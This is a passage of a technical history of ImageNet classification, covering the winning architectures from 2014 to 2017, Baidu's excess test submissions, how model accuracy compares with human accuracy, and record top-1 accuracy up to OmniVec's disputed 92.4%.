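The runner-up, the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford (VGG), used small filters throughout. Two stacked layers of 3-by-3 filters cover the same area of the image as one layer of 5-by-5 filters, and three cover the same area as one layer of 7-by-7 filters. If each layer takes in and puts out *C* grids of numbers, the three 3-by-3 layers need 3 × 3² × *C*² = 27*C*² weights, whereas the 7-by-7 layer needs 49*C*². The three layers also combine their inputs in three steps rather than one. The group built networks with up to 19 layers this way and got an error of 7.3%.

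The winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had 22 layers. At each level it applied filters of several sizes side by side and passed on all the results together, because the same kind of object can fill the picture or only a small corner of it. Doing this at every level would normally take too much computation, so the network first reduced the number of grids with 1-by-1 filters, which mix only the values at a single position. In one early block, for example, 5-by-5 filters turn 192 grids into 32 new ones. Done directly, this would take 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 multiplications for each position in the image. Reducing the 192 grids to 16 first brings the total to 15,872, about a tenth as many. Because of savings like these, GoogLeNet had about one-twelfth as many weights as AlexNet.

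The winning score of 6.7% also depended heavily on averaging. A single copy of GoogLeNet, given one crop of each image, had a validation error of about 10%. Averaging its output over 144 crops of each image lowered this to 7.9%, and averaging over seven copies as well lowered it to 6.7%. Averaging therefore removed a third of the single network's errors without any improvement in the design, but it required about a thousand times as much computation per image. Contest scores from these years show the best a team could do with plenty of computing, and a single network in ordinary use did noticeably worse.

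Russakovsky and colleagues tested whether the differences between entries could be due to chance. They repeatedly drew random samples from the test images, measured each entry's error rate on every sample, and took the range that contained 99.9% of the results. The range was 6.40% to 6.92% for GoogLeNet and 7.05% to 7.60% for VGG. By this standard, the winners of 2012, 2013 and 2014 were clearly better than their runners-up.

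The organisers also measured accuracy by class, using the best result for each class from any entry from 2012 to 2014. This overstates accuracy somewhat, because the winner is picked after the fact. Accuracy on this measure was 94.6% overall. It was 100% on 121 of the classes but as low as 59% on the hardest, which included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants. Natural objects were easier to classify than man-made ones (97.0% against 92.8%), and objects with some surface texture were easier than plain ones. The size of the object in the picture made little difference. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that the dataset was "far from saturated", which fits the clear gaps between the top entries.

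### Baidu's extra submissions

The organisers limited teams to two submissions a week because each score from their server revealed a little about the secret test labels. In the first half of 2015, three companies reported error rates below 5% using the server: Microsoft (4.94%), Google (4.82%) and the Chinese search company Baidu (4.58%).

On 2 June 2015 the organisers announced that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, about four times as many as the rules allowed. More than 40 of the submissions fell within five days in March. The organisers said the team's results might not be comparable with those of other teams and asked it not to submit again for 12 months. Baidu apologised and later dismissed the researcher who had led the work.

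The organisers named two ways in which extra submissions help. A team can try many nearly identical systems and report the luckiest, and it can use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further. The first advantage is easier to estimate than the second. At an error of 4.6%, chance typically moves a score on 100,000 images by about 0.07 points. If 200 equally good systems made unrelated mistakes, the best would score about 0.18 points better than their true level. Versions of one system make mostly the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points, so luck of this kind could explain much of it but probably not all.

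Baidu's possible gain mattered a great deal in a race between companies, but it hardly shows on the curve of record scores. It was a small fraction of a percentage point in a year when the winning error rate fell by three points, and Microsoft's next entry beat all three scores within months.

### Residual connections in 2015

By 2015 researchers knew that deeper networks tended to be more accurate, but adding layers had stopped improving accuracy. A team at Microsoft Research compared networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the deeper one made more mistakes, even on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle a deeper network should never be worse on its training images, because its extra layers could pass their input along unchanged. The training procedure evidently failed to find that solution.

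The team's remedy was to make it the starting point. In a residual network, or ResNet, a shortcut carries the input *x* of a small group of layers past them and adds it to their output *F*(*x*), so the group produces

*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*)

With the shortcuts, the layers only have to learn what to change in their input. If nothing needs changing, their weights only need to shrink towards zero. The shortcuts also help in training, which calculates how each weight should change by passing an error signal backwards from the last layer to the first. In a very deep network this signal can fade or become distorted on the way, and the shortcuts give it a direct path.

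A comparison on ImageNet isolated the effect of shortcuts. Without them, going from 18 layers to 34 raised top-1 error on the validation set from 27.9% to 28.5%. With them, the same change lowered it from 27.9% to 25.0%. Microsoft's contest entry combined six residual networks of up to 152 layers and won with a top-5 error of 3.57%. This was below the 5.1% the organisers had measured for a trained person.

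The official ImageNet results make it hard to give residual connections all the credit. Google's entry, ReCeption, which had no residual connections, came second with an error rate of 3.581% to Microsoft's 3.567%, a difference of 14 images in 100,000. In a two-sided test, that lead would be significant at the 5% level only if there were about 50 images or fewer that only one of the two systems got right. Two such different systems, with more than 3,500 mistakes each, almost certainly disagreed on more images than that, so the result was effectively a tie.

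Both entries used batch normalisation, which Google researchers had introduced early that year. During training, it rescales each layer's outputs so that they have a standard average and spread across a small batch of images. Later layers then don't have to keep adapting to shifts in the scale of their input, and training goes much faster. Google researchers later added residual connections to their design and found that it learned considerably faster but was only slightly more accurate in the end. Residual connections made very deep networks practical, but the record relative fall in the error rate in 2015 probably had several causes.

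### Ensembles in 2016

The 2016 winner introduced no comparable new idea. Trimps-Soushen, a team from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, won with an error rate of 2.991%. In the results ImageNet published, the team describes combining several existing types of network, including residual networks, a wider variant of them and two of Google's designs, and giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Combining different designs works better than combining copies of the same one because their mistakes overlap less. Google researchers had reached 3.08% on the test set earlier that year by combining four networks, so the winning entry lowered the record by less than 0.1 percentage points.

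The second and third teams were close behind the winner, with errors of 3.031% and 3.042%, and only 51 images separated first place from third. Ten of the 14 classification teams beat Microsoft's winning score from the previous year, but none by much. Almost every team had now adopted the methods of 2015, and most were refining the same few designs.

The second-placed entry, ResNeXt, did contain a new design. It split the filters in each block of a residual network into many parallel groups. In tests, adding groups raised accuracy more than adding layers or widening them, for the same amount of calculation. The next year's winner used ResNeXt as a base.

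### Squeeze-and-excitation in 2017

WMW, a team from the driving-software company Momenta and the University of Oxford, won the last contest with an error rate of 2.251%. The team added squeeze-and-excitation blocks to existing networks. A convolutional filter responds to only a small area of the image, at least in the early layers. The block uses information from the whole image to adjust how much each filter's output counts.

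It works in two steps. The squeeze step replaces each grid of filter outputs by its average, so that a layer with *C* filters is summed up in a list *z* of *C* numbers. In the excitation step, two small layers with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ turn this list into another of the same length,

*s* = σ(*W*₂ max(0, *W*₁*z*))

where σ is an S-shaped function that keeps every value between 0 and 1. The network then multiplies each filter's grid by its value in *s*. In a photograph with a lot of water, for example, a network could learn to give more weight to filters that respond to fins and less to those that respond to fur.

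The blocks add very little computation. When the team added them to a 50-layer residual network, its validation error fell from 7.5% to 6.6%, almost the same as an ordinary 101-layer residual network's. The winning entry combined several networks, including a 152-layer ResNeXt with the new blocks added, according to the team's slides, which ImageNet published.

The top scores in 2017 were further apart than in the previous two years. Trimps-Soushen came second with an error of 2.481%, or 230 more mistakes than the winner, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The next two teams had errors of 2.740% and 2.962%, so all four beat the winning score of 2016. There were therefore still measurable differences between the best systems in the contest's final year, and the contest was not yet saturated.

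Park and colleagues also list the entries that used outside training data. With it, one team's error fell from 2.74% to 2.71% and another's rose from 2.96% to 3.00%, so by then extra images no longer helped much, at least in the amounts and with the methods these teams used.

### When the slowdown began

The date of the slowdown depends on the scale used. On a plain accuracy plot, a reader could reasonably date it from 2013, because accuracy rose most in 2012 and no later year brought much more than half of that gain. In relative terms, progress was still speeding up at that point. The largest relative fall in errors came in 2015, when the winner made 46% fewer mistakes than the previous year's winner. Log-odds, the third of the scales introduced earlier, also rose more in 2015 (by 0.66) than in 2012 (by 0.57).

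After 2015 the curve flattens on all three scales. The winning error halved about every 17 months from 2011 to 2015, but at the 2015 to 2017 rate, halving it would have taken three years. The log-odds rose by only 0.18 in 2016 and 0.29 in 2017. Two contests are little evidence for a trend, and the gain was larger in 2017 than in 2016 on every scale, but the slowdown is too large to result from the choice of scale.

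Participation figures are mixed evidence on whether interest was fading. Park and colleagues counted entries across all the contest's tasks, which by 2015 included finding objects in images and in video. Entries fell to 15 in 2011, rose every year to a peak of 172 in 2016, and fell to 115 in 2017. The official results show 23 teams in classification in 2015 but only 14 in 2016, so some of the effort had already moved to the newer tasks while the total was still growing. In 2017, error fell more than it had in 2016 despite a third fewer entries overall, so the number of competitors does not track progress closely.

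The results for object detection are more informative. Systems had to find and name every object from 200 classes, and were scored by mean average precision, which rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. The winning score was 23% in 2013 and 44% in 2014. It rose by 18 points in 2015, four in 2016 and seven in 2017, when it reached 73%. Progress in detection therefore slowed in 2016 and picked up a little in 2017, as it did in classification, even though detection scores were far from 100%. Some of the detection test images changed over time, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 2016 slowdown had something to do with a pause between new methods, and that a shortage of remaining errors in classification was at most part of the reason.

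### Why the organisers ended the contest

Alex Berg, one of the organisers, recalled in 2017 that they had tried to retire one part of the contest in 2014, but that companies including Google and Facebook objected because they liked having a central benchmark. Companies could use a single number to show how good their systems were.

In *Where have we been?*, the founders' talk at the final workshop, Li and Deng (2017) reported that over eight years classification error had fallen tenfold and detection had improved threefold. They then discussed what the contest did not measure. Their main example was a photograph of a man weighing himself while someone behind him secretly presses a foot on the scale and others look on laughing. A recognition system can label the people, the scale and the room, but to understand the scene it would also have to work out that the foot adds to the reading, that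 the man doesn't know, and that this is a prank. Li and Deng presented this sort of understanding as the next goal, and pointed to newer datasets that include descriptions of images, questions about them and the relationships between objects.

Other accounts from that time also describe a change of subject. ImageNet (2017) announced a workshop on unanswered questions and future directions, including vision for robots. *New computer vision challenge wants to teach robots to see in 3D* (2017) reported that a 3D vision contest was to replace the old one the following year. None of these reasons requires classification to have reached the highest score its labels allowed. The organisers judged that further gains on the task were worth less than progress on harder ones, and that is a reason to move on even if a benchmark can still separate the best systems.

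The dataset stayed online, but on 26 July 2017, the day of the workshop, ImageNet handed the contest over to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions (ImageNet, 2017). Li and Deng attributed the choice to Kaggle's community of more than a million people and a wish to make data widely accessible. The tasks that moved were locating objects in images, detecting them in images and detecting them in video, which left plain classification without a yearly contest of its own.

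## The comparison with human accuracy on ImageNet

An error rate of 3.57% is hard to judge without knowing how well people do on the same images. The human error rate that researchers usually quote, 5.1%, comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 of the test images by hand in 2014. Several systems beat his score within six months, and parts of the press concluded that computers now recognised images better than people did.

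### Where the 5.1% comes from

People had checked ImageNet's labels by answering yes or no to one class at a time, which is much easier than choosing among 1,000. To give people the same task as the programs, Karpathy built a web page that showed a test image beside the full list of classes, with 13 training images next to each name and similar classes close together. The person searched or scrolled through the list and picked five classes.

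*What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes how hard it was to find anyone who could label the images accurately. Karpathy considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers, then students, and then held a labelling session in his own lab, where people already knew the dataset. He also tried using GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list to about 100 classes, but people still overlooked the right class, and their error rates ran as high as 13 to 15%. He finally practised on 500 validation images himself, then labelled the 1,500 test images at about one a minute.

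Karpathy got 76 images wrong, or 5.1%. On the same set of images, GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got 102 wrong, or 6.8%, almost the same as its error on the full test set. Russakovsky and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.022 for the difference, from a test that treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples. A paired comparison is more sensitive and uses only the images that one of them got wrong and the other got right, which were 72 for GoogLeNet and 46 for Karpathy. The difference of 26 is well above the 18.5 required by the formula used earlier for MNIST, so Karpathy's lead was very probably real.

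A second person practised on only 100 images and then got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same images. Nearly half of this person's mistakes came from not noticing that the right class was on the list. Practice probably explains much of the gap between the two people, but comparing one person at each level of practice can't separate the effect of practice from that of ability.

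The two people labelled 204 of the same images. If an image counts as correct when either of them got it right, the error rate falls to 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. This comparison favours the humans, because together they had up to ten guesses per image and nobody had to choose between their answers. The 2.4% figure also rests on just five images that both got wrong, two of which were mislabelled, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. Still, at least one of the two people was wrong on 30 images, so their mistakes overlapped very little, and a group of people would probably do better than any one of them.

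### What Karpathy and GoogLeNet got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the mistakes on the 1,500 images by cause. The last row of the table is each total minus the other rows.

| Cause | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar classes, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the class was on the list | 18 | |
| Too few example images of the class | 4 | |
| Several listed objects in one picture | 12 | 24 |
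| Wrong label | about 5 | about 5 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changes colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, statue, toy or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |
| Other | about 9 | about 25 |
| Total | 76 | 102 |

GoogLeNet had trouble with small objects, such as an ant on a flower stem or the sunglasses on a standing person. People are good at using the rest of the scene to identify such objects. For example, a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are enough to suggest a quill. Karpathy's mistakes came mostly from gaps in knowledge. ImageNet-1k has about 120 dog breeds, and the 13 example pictures of each don't always show how much a breed varies. If all 13 pictures of a kelpie show black dogs, a person may wrongly rule out a brown one.

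At least 22 of Karpathy's 76 mistakes came from unfamiliarity with the list or the examples. Without those mistakes his error rate would have been 3.6%, and with perfect knowledge of breeds and species as well it would have been under 2%. In a February 2015 update, Karpathy estimated from his own mistakes that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. He argued that human accuracy is a curve, with more effort and expertise leading to fewer errors. His 5.1% and his labmates' 15% are two points on that curve.

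Later work on a different task supports this. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people on 960 questions about images, taken from ten benchmarks and cut down to two possible answers each. People got 67% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second. Kang and colleagues also checked the reports on 101 such benchmarks. About half gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for the people tested.

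### The announcements of early 2015

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% for a combination of six networks built at Microsoft. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first result to surpass human performance on the challenge, and they made that claim in the paper's subtitle. Within days, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) at Google reported 4.82% in *Batch Normalization*, also with six networks, and noted that this was more accurate than human raters were estimated to be. Baidu then reported 4.58%, but that result was disputed.

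None of these results was clearly better than Karpathy's. He made 76 mistakes on 1,500 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 6.3% for his true error rate, and all three companies' scores lie inside that range. Microsoft's lead over him amounts to two images in 1,500. The first contest result clearly below the range was Microsoft's winning 3.57% in December 2015. By then systems had passed Karpathy, but one person's score is weak evidence about humans in general.

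Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that a better score on this dataset did not mean that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that programs still made obvious errors on everyday categories. Their system got every test image right in 113 of the classes but failed on 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights. Jian Sun, one of the researchers, made the same point in Microsoft's announcement, Eckel's *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*. Sun said that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow and computers are not perfect at it, but computers are better at telling breeds of sheep apart.

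The press was less careful. Johnson (2015), in *Microsoft, Google Beat Humans at Image Recognition*, grouped the result with computer victories at chess, poker and the quiz show Jeopardy, and told readers to check image recognition off the list. The comparison with chess is poor because chess programs had beaten the best players in the world, who had trained for most of their lives, whereas the image classifiers were compared with Karpathy, a researcher who had spent about a week on the task.

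### Five trained people against the models of 2020

The most thorough comparison came five years later. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, first changed the scoring, to avoid both the leniency of top-5 and the harshness of top-1. They allowed one guess per image but accepted any correct answer. If *p*ᵢ is the guess for image *i* and *L*ᵢ is the set of all classes that correctly apply to it, then over *N* images

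multi-label accuracy = (number of images with *p*ᵢ in *L*ᵢ) / *N*

To find the correct classes, researchers collected the top predictions of 72 models on about 40,000 images. Three of the researchers then spent three months judging all 182,597 distinct predictions right or wrong. Multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 percentage points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy, but the ranking of the models changed little.

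Five of the paper's co-authors took the test themselves, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to give up the time. They practised on 3,000 validation images, with extra exercises on groups such as terriers, monkeys and rays, and wrote a guide to 431 of the classes. They also consulted a dog show judge with 20 years of experience. Each then labelled 2,000 images over four weeks, and could refer to the guide and 100 training images per class. Half the images came from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a new set that Recht and colleagues had collected by the original method.

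The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent. The column for living things is calculated from the two columns before it, on the basis that the sample had one image per class, with 590 classes of objects and 410 of animals and other organisms.

| | ImageNet, all | Objects | Living things | New images, all | New images, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9 | 97.0 | 85 | 91.1 | 96.7 |
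| Person B | 94.7 | 98.3 | 90 | 93.9 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 99.1 | 92 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 98.8 | 91 | 94.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 98.8 | 95 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-50 (2015 design) | 84.2 | 82.5 | 87 | 75.7 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5 | 95.0 | 96 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

On the original images, the best model, helped by pretraining on a billion Instagram photographs, scored in the middle of the human range. Person E beat it by 1.8 points (p = 0.037), but this is weak evidence of a real difference because E was the best of five people. Shankar and colleagues describe the latest models as on a par with their best participant, which seems a fair reading of the overall score.

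The overall score combines two large differences that nearly cancel out. On objects, every person beat every model. Person C got about five of the 590 wrong, and the best model got about 30 wrong. On living things, the best model did slightly better than any of the five people, even after the people had trained for the task. The hardest images show the same split. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 images, and 19 of those were of objects, including a cup and a nail.

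The 2015 claims look premature by this measure. Shankar and colleagues found that all five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than models at the time. Part of the reversal comes from better preparation, since these people had six times as much practice as Karpathy and could consult far more examples. Part comes from allowing one guess instead of five, which is harder on a system that can identify objects only roughly.

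The difference between people and models was clearer on the new images. People scored within a point of their accuracy on the original set, while models lost 5 to 8 points, leaving persons C, D and E all clearly better than the best model. Human accuracy evidently depends less than model accuracy on which collection a photograph came from, so a comparison on the original images alone makes models look closer to people than they are on new ones.

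One objection to the study is that the participants helped decide which answers were correct. Persons A, B and C had judged the models' guesses before the test, and all five reviewed the answers afterwards. Shankar and colleagues tried to limit the bias by keeping A, B and C away from the images for six months and, during the final review, hiding each person's own answers among guesses from models. D and E had never seen the images before the test and still did better than the best model on both sets, so memory of the images cannot explain the result. Shared human mistakes are harder to rule out. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), people re-examined images on which the language model GPT-4o disagreed with careful new labels, and they adopted or added the model's answer in about half of the single-label cases.

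### How long it took to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates how long programs took to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. The lower end is the median top-5 accuracy of five people who tried Karpathy's web page without practice or a time limit. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. The upper end is Karpathy's own score. AlexNet passed the median in 2012 and residual networks passed Karpathy's score in 2015, three years later. Reaching the lower end had taken over 14 years, counting from LeNet-5 in 1998, but that starting date is rather arbitrary, since LeNet-5 read digits and ImageNet did not yet exist.

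The three-year range depends heavily on whose scores set its start and end. The table compares several human scores with the error rates of the contest winners.

| Human reference | Top-5 error | First contest winner below it |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate of the five untrained people | 26% | 2011 (25.8%) |
| Median untrained person | 19% | 2012 (16.4%) |
| Annotator with 100 practice images | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
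| Most accurate untrained person | 11% | 2014 (6.7%) |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | 2015 (3.57%) |
| Karpathy's estimate for a group of experts | 3% | 2016 (2.99%) |
| Karpathy's optimistic limit | 2% | None by 2017 (2.25%) |

Programs took about three years just to pass everyone in a small group of untrained people. If the upper end of the human range is a group of experts, programs took either four years or more than five to reach it from the untrained median, depending on which of Karpathy's two guesses is right. These periods are all short compared with the decades of earlier work on image recognition. But they are based on top-5 error on one dataset, and on the multi-label measure the best person was still slightly ahead in 2020.

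### Whether passing people means the benchmark is saturated

Human accuracy on a benchmark can be well below the highest accuracy possible. Systems passed Karpathy's 5.1% error in 2015, and the contest's winning error still fell from 3.57% that year to 2.25% in 2017. Error could fall this far below Karpathy's because many of his mistakes, such as forgetting that a class existed or not knowing a breed, are ones that a program can avoid with enough training images.

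His other mistakes suggest roughly how low the error rate could go. He missed about 17 of the 1,500 images, or 1.1%, because the label was wrong or the picture showed many of the listed objects, which made several answers equally good. More skill would not reliably have prevented these mistakes. If that share is typical, perhaps half of the 2017 winner's errors were avoidable. This estimate comes from one person's mistakes on a small sample, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

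Progress in the contest slowed just after systems passed the human score, and some researchers may well have lost interest once the press had declared the contest won. But progress in object detection slowed in the same year without any comparable announcement, so lost interest can explain only part of the slowdown.

A model that matches people's average accuracy can still misclassify images that they find easy. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined the remaining errors of models that scored above 97% on multi-label accuracy, about the level of Shankar and colleagues' best participant. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were acceptable answers, but 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

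## ImageNet top-1 accuracy from 2015 to 2026

After 2015, researchers increasingly compared single networks by top-1 accuracy on the validation set, which is the share of images a network labels correctly on its first guess. The contest's measure, the top-5 error of ensembles on secret images, fell out of use. At the end of 2015 the best single networks scored just under 80%. The record passed 90% around 2020 and reached 91.0% in May 2022. It has hardly moved since, apart from one outlying result of 92.4%.

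| Date | System | Top-1 accuracy | Weights (millions) | Outside training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | ResNet-50 (for reference) | 76.1% | 26 | None |
| 2019 | EfficientNet | 84.4% | 66 | None |
| June 2019 | FixResNeXt | 86.4% | 829 | About 1 billion |
| November 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 480 | 300 million |
| March 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 480 | 300 million |
| June 2021 | ViT-G | 90.45% | 1,843 | 3 billion |
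| June 2021 | CoAtNet | 90.88% | 2,440 | 3 billion |
| March 2022 | Model soup (BASIC-L) | 90.98% | 2,440 | Billions |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 2,100 | Almost 5 billion |
| February 2023 | BASIC-L with Lion | 91.1% | 2,440 | Billions |

Most of these figures come from OpenCodePapers, a public list of benchmark results, and from *The Current State of the Art in Deep Learning for Image Classification*, in which Byerly, Kalganova and Ott review the 40 highest scores. OpenCodePapers seems to date each score by its paper's first version, so a result added in a later revision can look older than it is. This is probably true of the 90.2% for Meta Pseudo Labels.

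Record accuracy rose faster after June 2019, then almost stopped rising after mid-2021. Its log-odds rose by about 0.5 between the end of 2015 and June 2019, and by 0.45 in the next two years, as researchers began to train on very large collections of images from outside ImageNet. In the 20 months after that, they rose by 0.03. Plain accuracy and the logarithm of error show the same pattern, so the choice of scale can't explain the flattening.

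### Searched and scaled architectures

In the contest years, people designed each network by hand. In neural architecture search, a program does part of that work. It proposes a design, trains it briefly, and uses the resulting accuracy as a reward to gradually learn to propose better designs. Google researchers used this method to find the small base network of the EfficientNet family. *MAPS* (2026), a study that tests vision models on computer-generated scenes, lists this network at 77.7% accuracy with 5.3 million weights, compared with 76.1% and 25.6 million for ResNet-50.

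The larger EfficientNets are scaled up from the smallest by a fixed rule. Each step multiplies the network's depth (number of layers) by about 1.2, its width (filters per layer) by about 1.1 and the resolution of its input images by about 1.15. Computation grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width and of resolution, so one step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9. A large version held the record in 2019, at 84.4%, without training on images from outside ImageNet.

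Better training procedures also raised scores, even for old designs. PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using TorchVision latest primitives* reports raising ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 4.7 points, to 80.9%, without changing the network's design. That gain is over half the difference between the original ResNet-50 and the EfficientNet record. When a new network's score is compared with an old network's original score, part of the improvement therefore comes from better training rather than the new design.

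### Outside photographs and self-training

From June 2019 the record holders all used images from outside ImageNet-1k. FixResNeXt, the best model in the comparison with five trained people, was pretrained on Instagram photographs with their hashtags as labels. It also corrected for a mismatch in object size between training and testing. Training usually enlarges a random part of each picture, while testing uses a central crop, so objects appear larger in training. Testing at a higher resolution, after briefly fine-tuning the last layers, mostly removes the difference.

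Noisy Student did not need labels for its outside images. A network trained on ImageNet (the teacher) first labels 300 million photographs. A second network at least as large (the student) then trains on both those photographs and ImageNet, with its images distorted and parts of the network switched off at random. Because the teacher labels undistorted images, the student has to reach the same answers under harder conditions, and it is usually more accurate than the teacher. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round.

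In Noisy Student, the teacher stays fixed while the student learns, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Meta Pseudo Labels trains both at once. After each update to the student, it measures the student's error on labelled ImageNet images and adjusts the teacher so that its next labels would reduce that error. Both methods used networks with 480 million weights and the same number of outside images, so the gain from 88.4% to 90.2% came mostly from the training method.

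Networks trained only on ImageNet-1k fell behind the overall record. The most accurate of them in the review by Byerly and colleagues was VOLO, a 2021 design with 296 million weights, which reached 87.1%. By then the overall record was 90.88%.

### Vision transformers and the price of a point

The vision transformer (ViT), which Google researchers introduced in October 2020, does without convolution. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each layer, every patch then collects information from all the others, an operation called attention. The layer uses learned weights to compute three lists for each patch *i*: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. The share of patch *j* in the new description of patch *i* is

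*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and the new description is the sum of *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ over all patches. A patch with a dog's ear can therefore draw on a patch with its paws in the very first layer, while a small convolutional filter covers only neighbouring pixels.

Attention compares every item with every other, so applying it to single pixels would take far too much computation. A 224-by-224-pixel image has about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, but only about 38,000 pairs of patches.

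A convolutional network has two useful assumptions built in: nearby pixels are related, and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer must learn most of this from examples, so it needs much more data. ViT, a transformer with 632 million weights trained on 300 million images from outside ImageNet, reached 88.55%, about the same as the best convolutional networks of the time. ViT-G, a later version, reached 90.45%, 1.9 points higher, with ten times as many outside images (three billion) and about three times as many weights (1,843 million).

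"Scaling Vision Transformers" found that ViT's error fell along a power law as computation increased more than a hundredfold. The improvement slowed at the top of that range, and the results suggested that even an infinitely large model would not reach 100% accuracy.

CoAtNet used convolution in its early stages and attention in its later ones. Its best version took 20,100 core-days to train on Google's AI chips and scored 0.43 points more than ViT-G. High scores did not require transformers. Nine of the 22 papers behind the top 40 results did not use them, and Meta Pseudo Labels passed 90% with a convolutional network.

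### Model soups, CoCa and Lion

A pretrained model usually goes through a further round of training on the target task, called fine-tuning. Researchers often fine-tune many copies with different settings and keep only the best. A model soup instead averages the weights of several copies:

*w* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ) / *k*

This works because all the copies start from the same pretrained weights and remain fairly similar. Averaging networks trained from different random starts usually produces a useless network. Unlike the ensembles of the contest years, a soup takes no more compute to run than one network. Soups raised the record from 90.88% to 90.94%, and then to 90.98% with BASIC-L, a model pretrained on images and text.

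Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, reached 91.0% with a model that learned from images and text in two ways at once. The first is contrastive training, which teaches the model to match pictures with their descriptions. For a batch of *N* pairs, let *x*ᵢ be the model's summary of image *i* and *y*ᵢ its summary of text *i*, each a list of numbers. Training reduces

−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*x*ᵢ·*y*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ᵢ·*y*ⱼ / τ) ]

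together with the same expression with images and texts exchanged. The constant τ controls how strongly the model must prefer the right match. The expression is small when each image is much more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. The second way is captioning, in which the model predicts the description word by word.

Yu and colleagues used Google's collection of three billion labelled images and about 1.8 billion web images paired with text. They turned the labels into phrases such as "a photo of the cat, animal" so that they could process both collections the same way. They also removed 3.6 million images that were too similar to those in the benchmarks they planned to use.

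CoCa scored 91.0% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. It scored 90.6% when the image part of the model stayed fixed and only a small final stage was trained on ImageNet, so most of what it needed for the benchmark came from pretraining. With no training on ImageNet images, it scored 86.3%, just below the record of June 2019, by comparing each picture with the names of the 1,000 classes and choosing the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, though Yu and colleagues note that pretraining may well have included examples of the same kinds of object.

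Nine months later, *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023) raised the record to 91.1% by changing the optimizer, the rule that turns error signals into changes to the weights. The new rule came from an evolutionary search, in which a program started from a standard optimizer, made random changes to copies of it, tested them on small tasks that took up to 20 minutes each, and kept the more successful ones. Each run produced 200,000 to 300,000 candidates, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. The resulting optimizer, Lion, keeps a running average of past error signals and uses only its sign, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount.

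Switching to the Lion optimizer raised BASIC-L's zero-shot accuracy from 85.7% to 88.3%, but its fine-tuned accuracy only from 90.9% to 91.1%. This suggests that fine-tuned models had little left to gain on these labels, even if the models themselves were still improving. The size of the zero-shot gain depends on the model and on the optimizer Lion replaces. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), which describes training on industrial amounts of data, reports a zero-shot gain of only 0.3% from switching to Lion.

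### The outlying 92.4%

Srivastava and Sharma (2023), of the company TensorTour, reported the highest published score, 92.4%, in *OmniVec*. They trained one shared transformer on images, video, sound, text, depth maps and 3D shapes, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. A plain vision transformer enlarged to a similar size reached 89.1% in their tests, and they attribute the difference to what the shared model learned from other kinds of data.

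If OmniVec's 92.4% is correct, a handful of public datasets did more for ImageNet accuracy than Google's billions of images. There are reasons to hesitate before treating that score as the highest reached. OpenCodePapers lists the follow-up model, OmniVec2, at 89.3%. The 2023 paper also gives two different scores for OmniVec on a set of scene photographs, 63.5% in a table and 61.6% in the text. Codesota's ranking *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, updated in May 2026, still puts CoCa first. A top score of 91.1% fits much better with what other large models achieved.

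### Gains smaller than the noise

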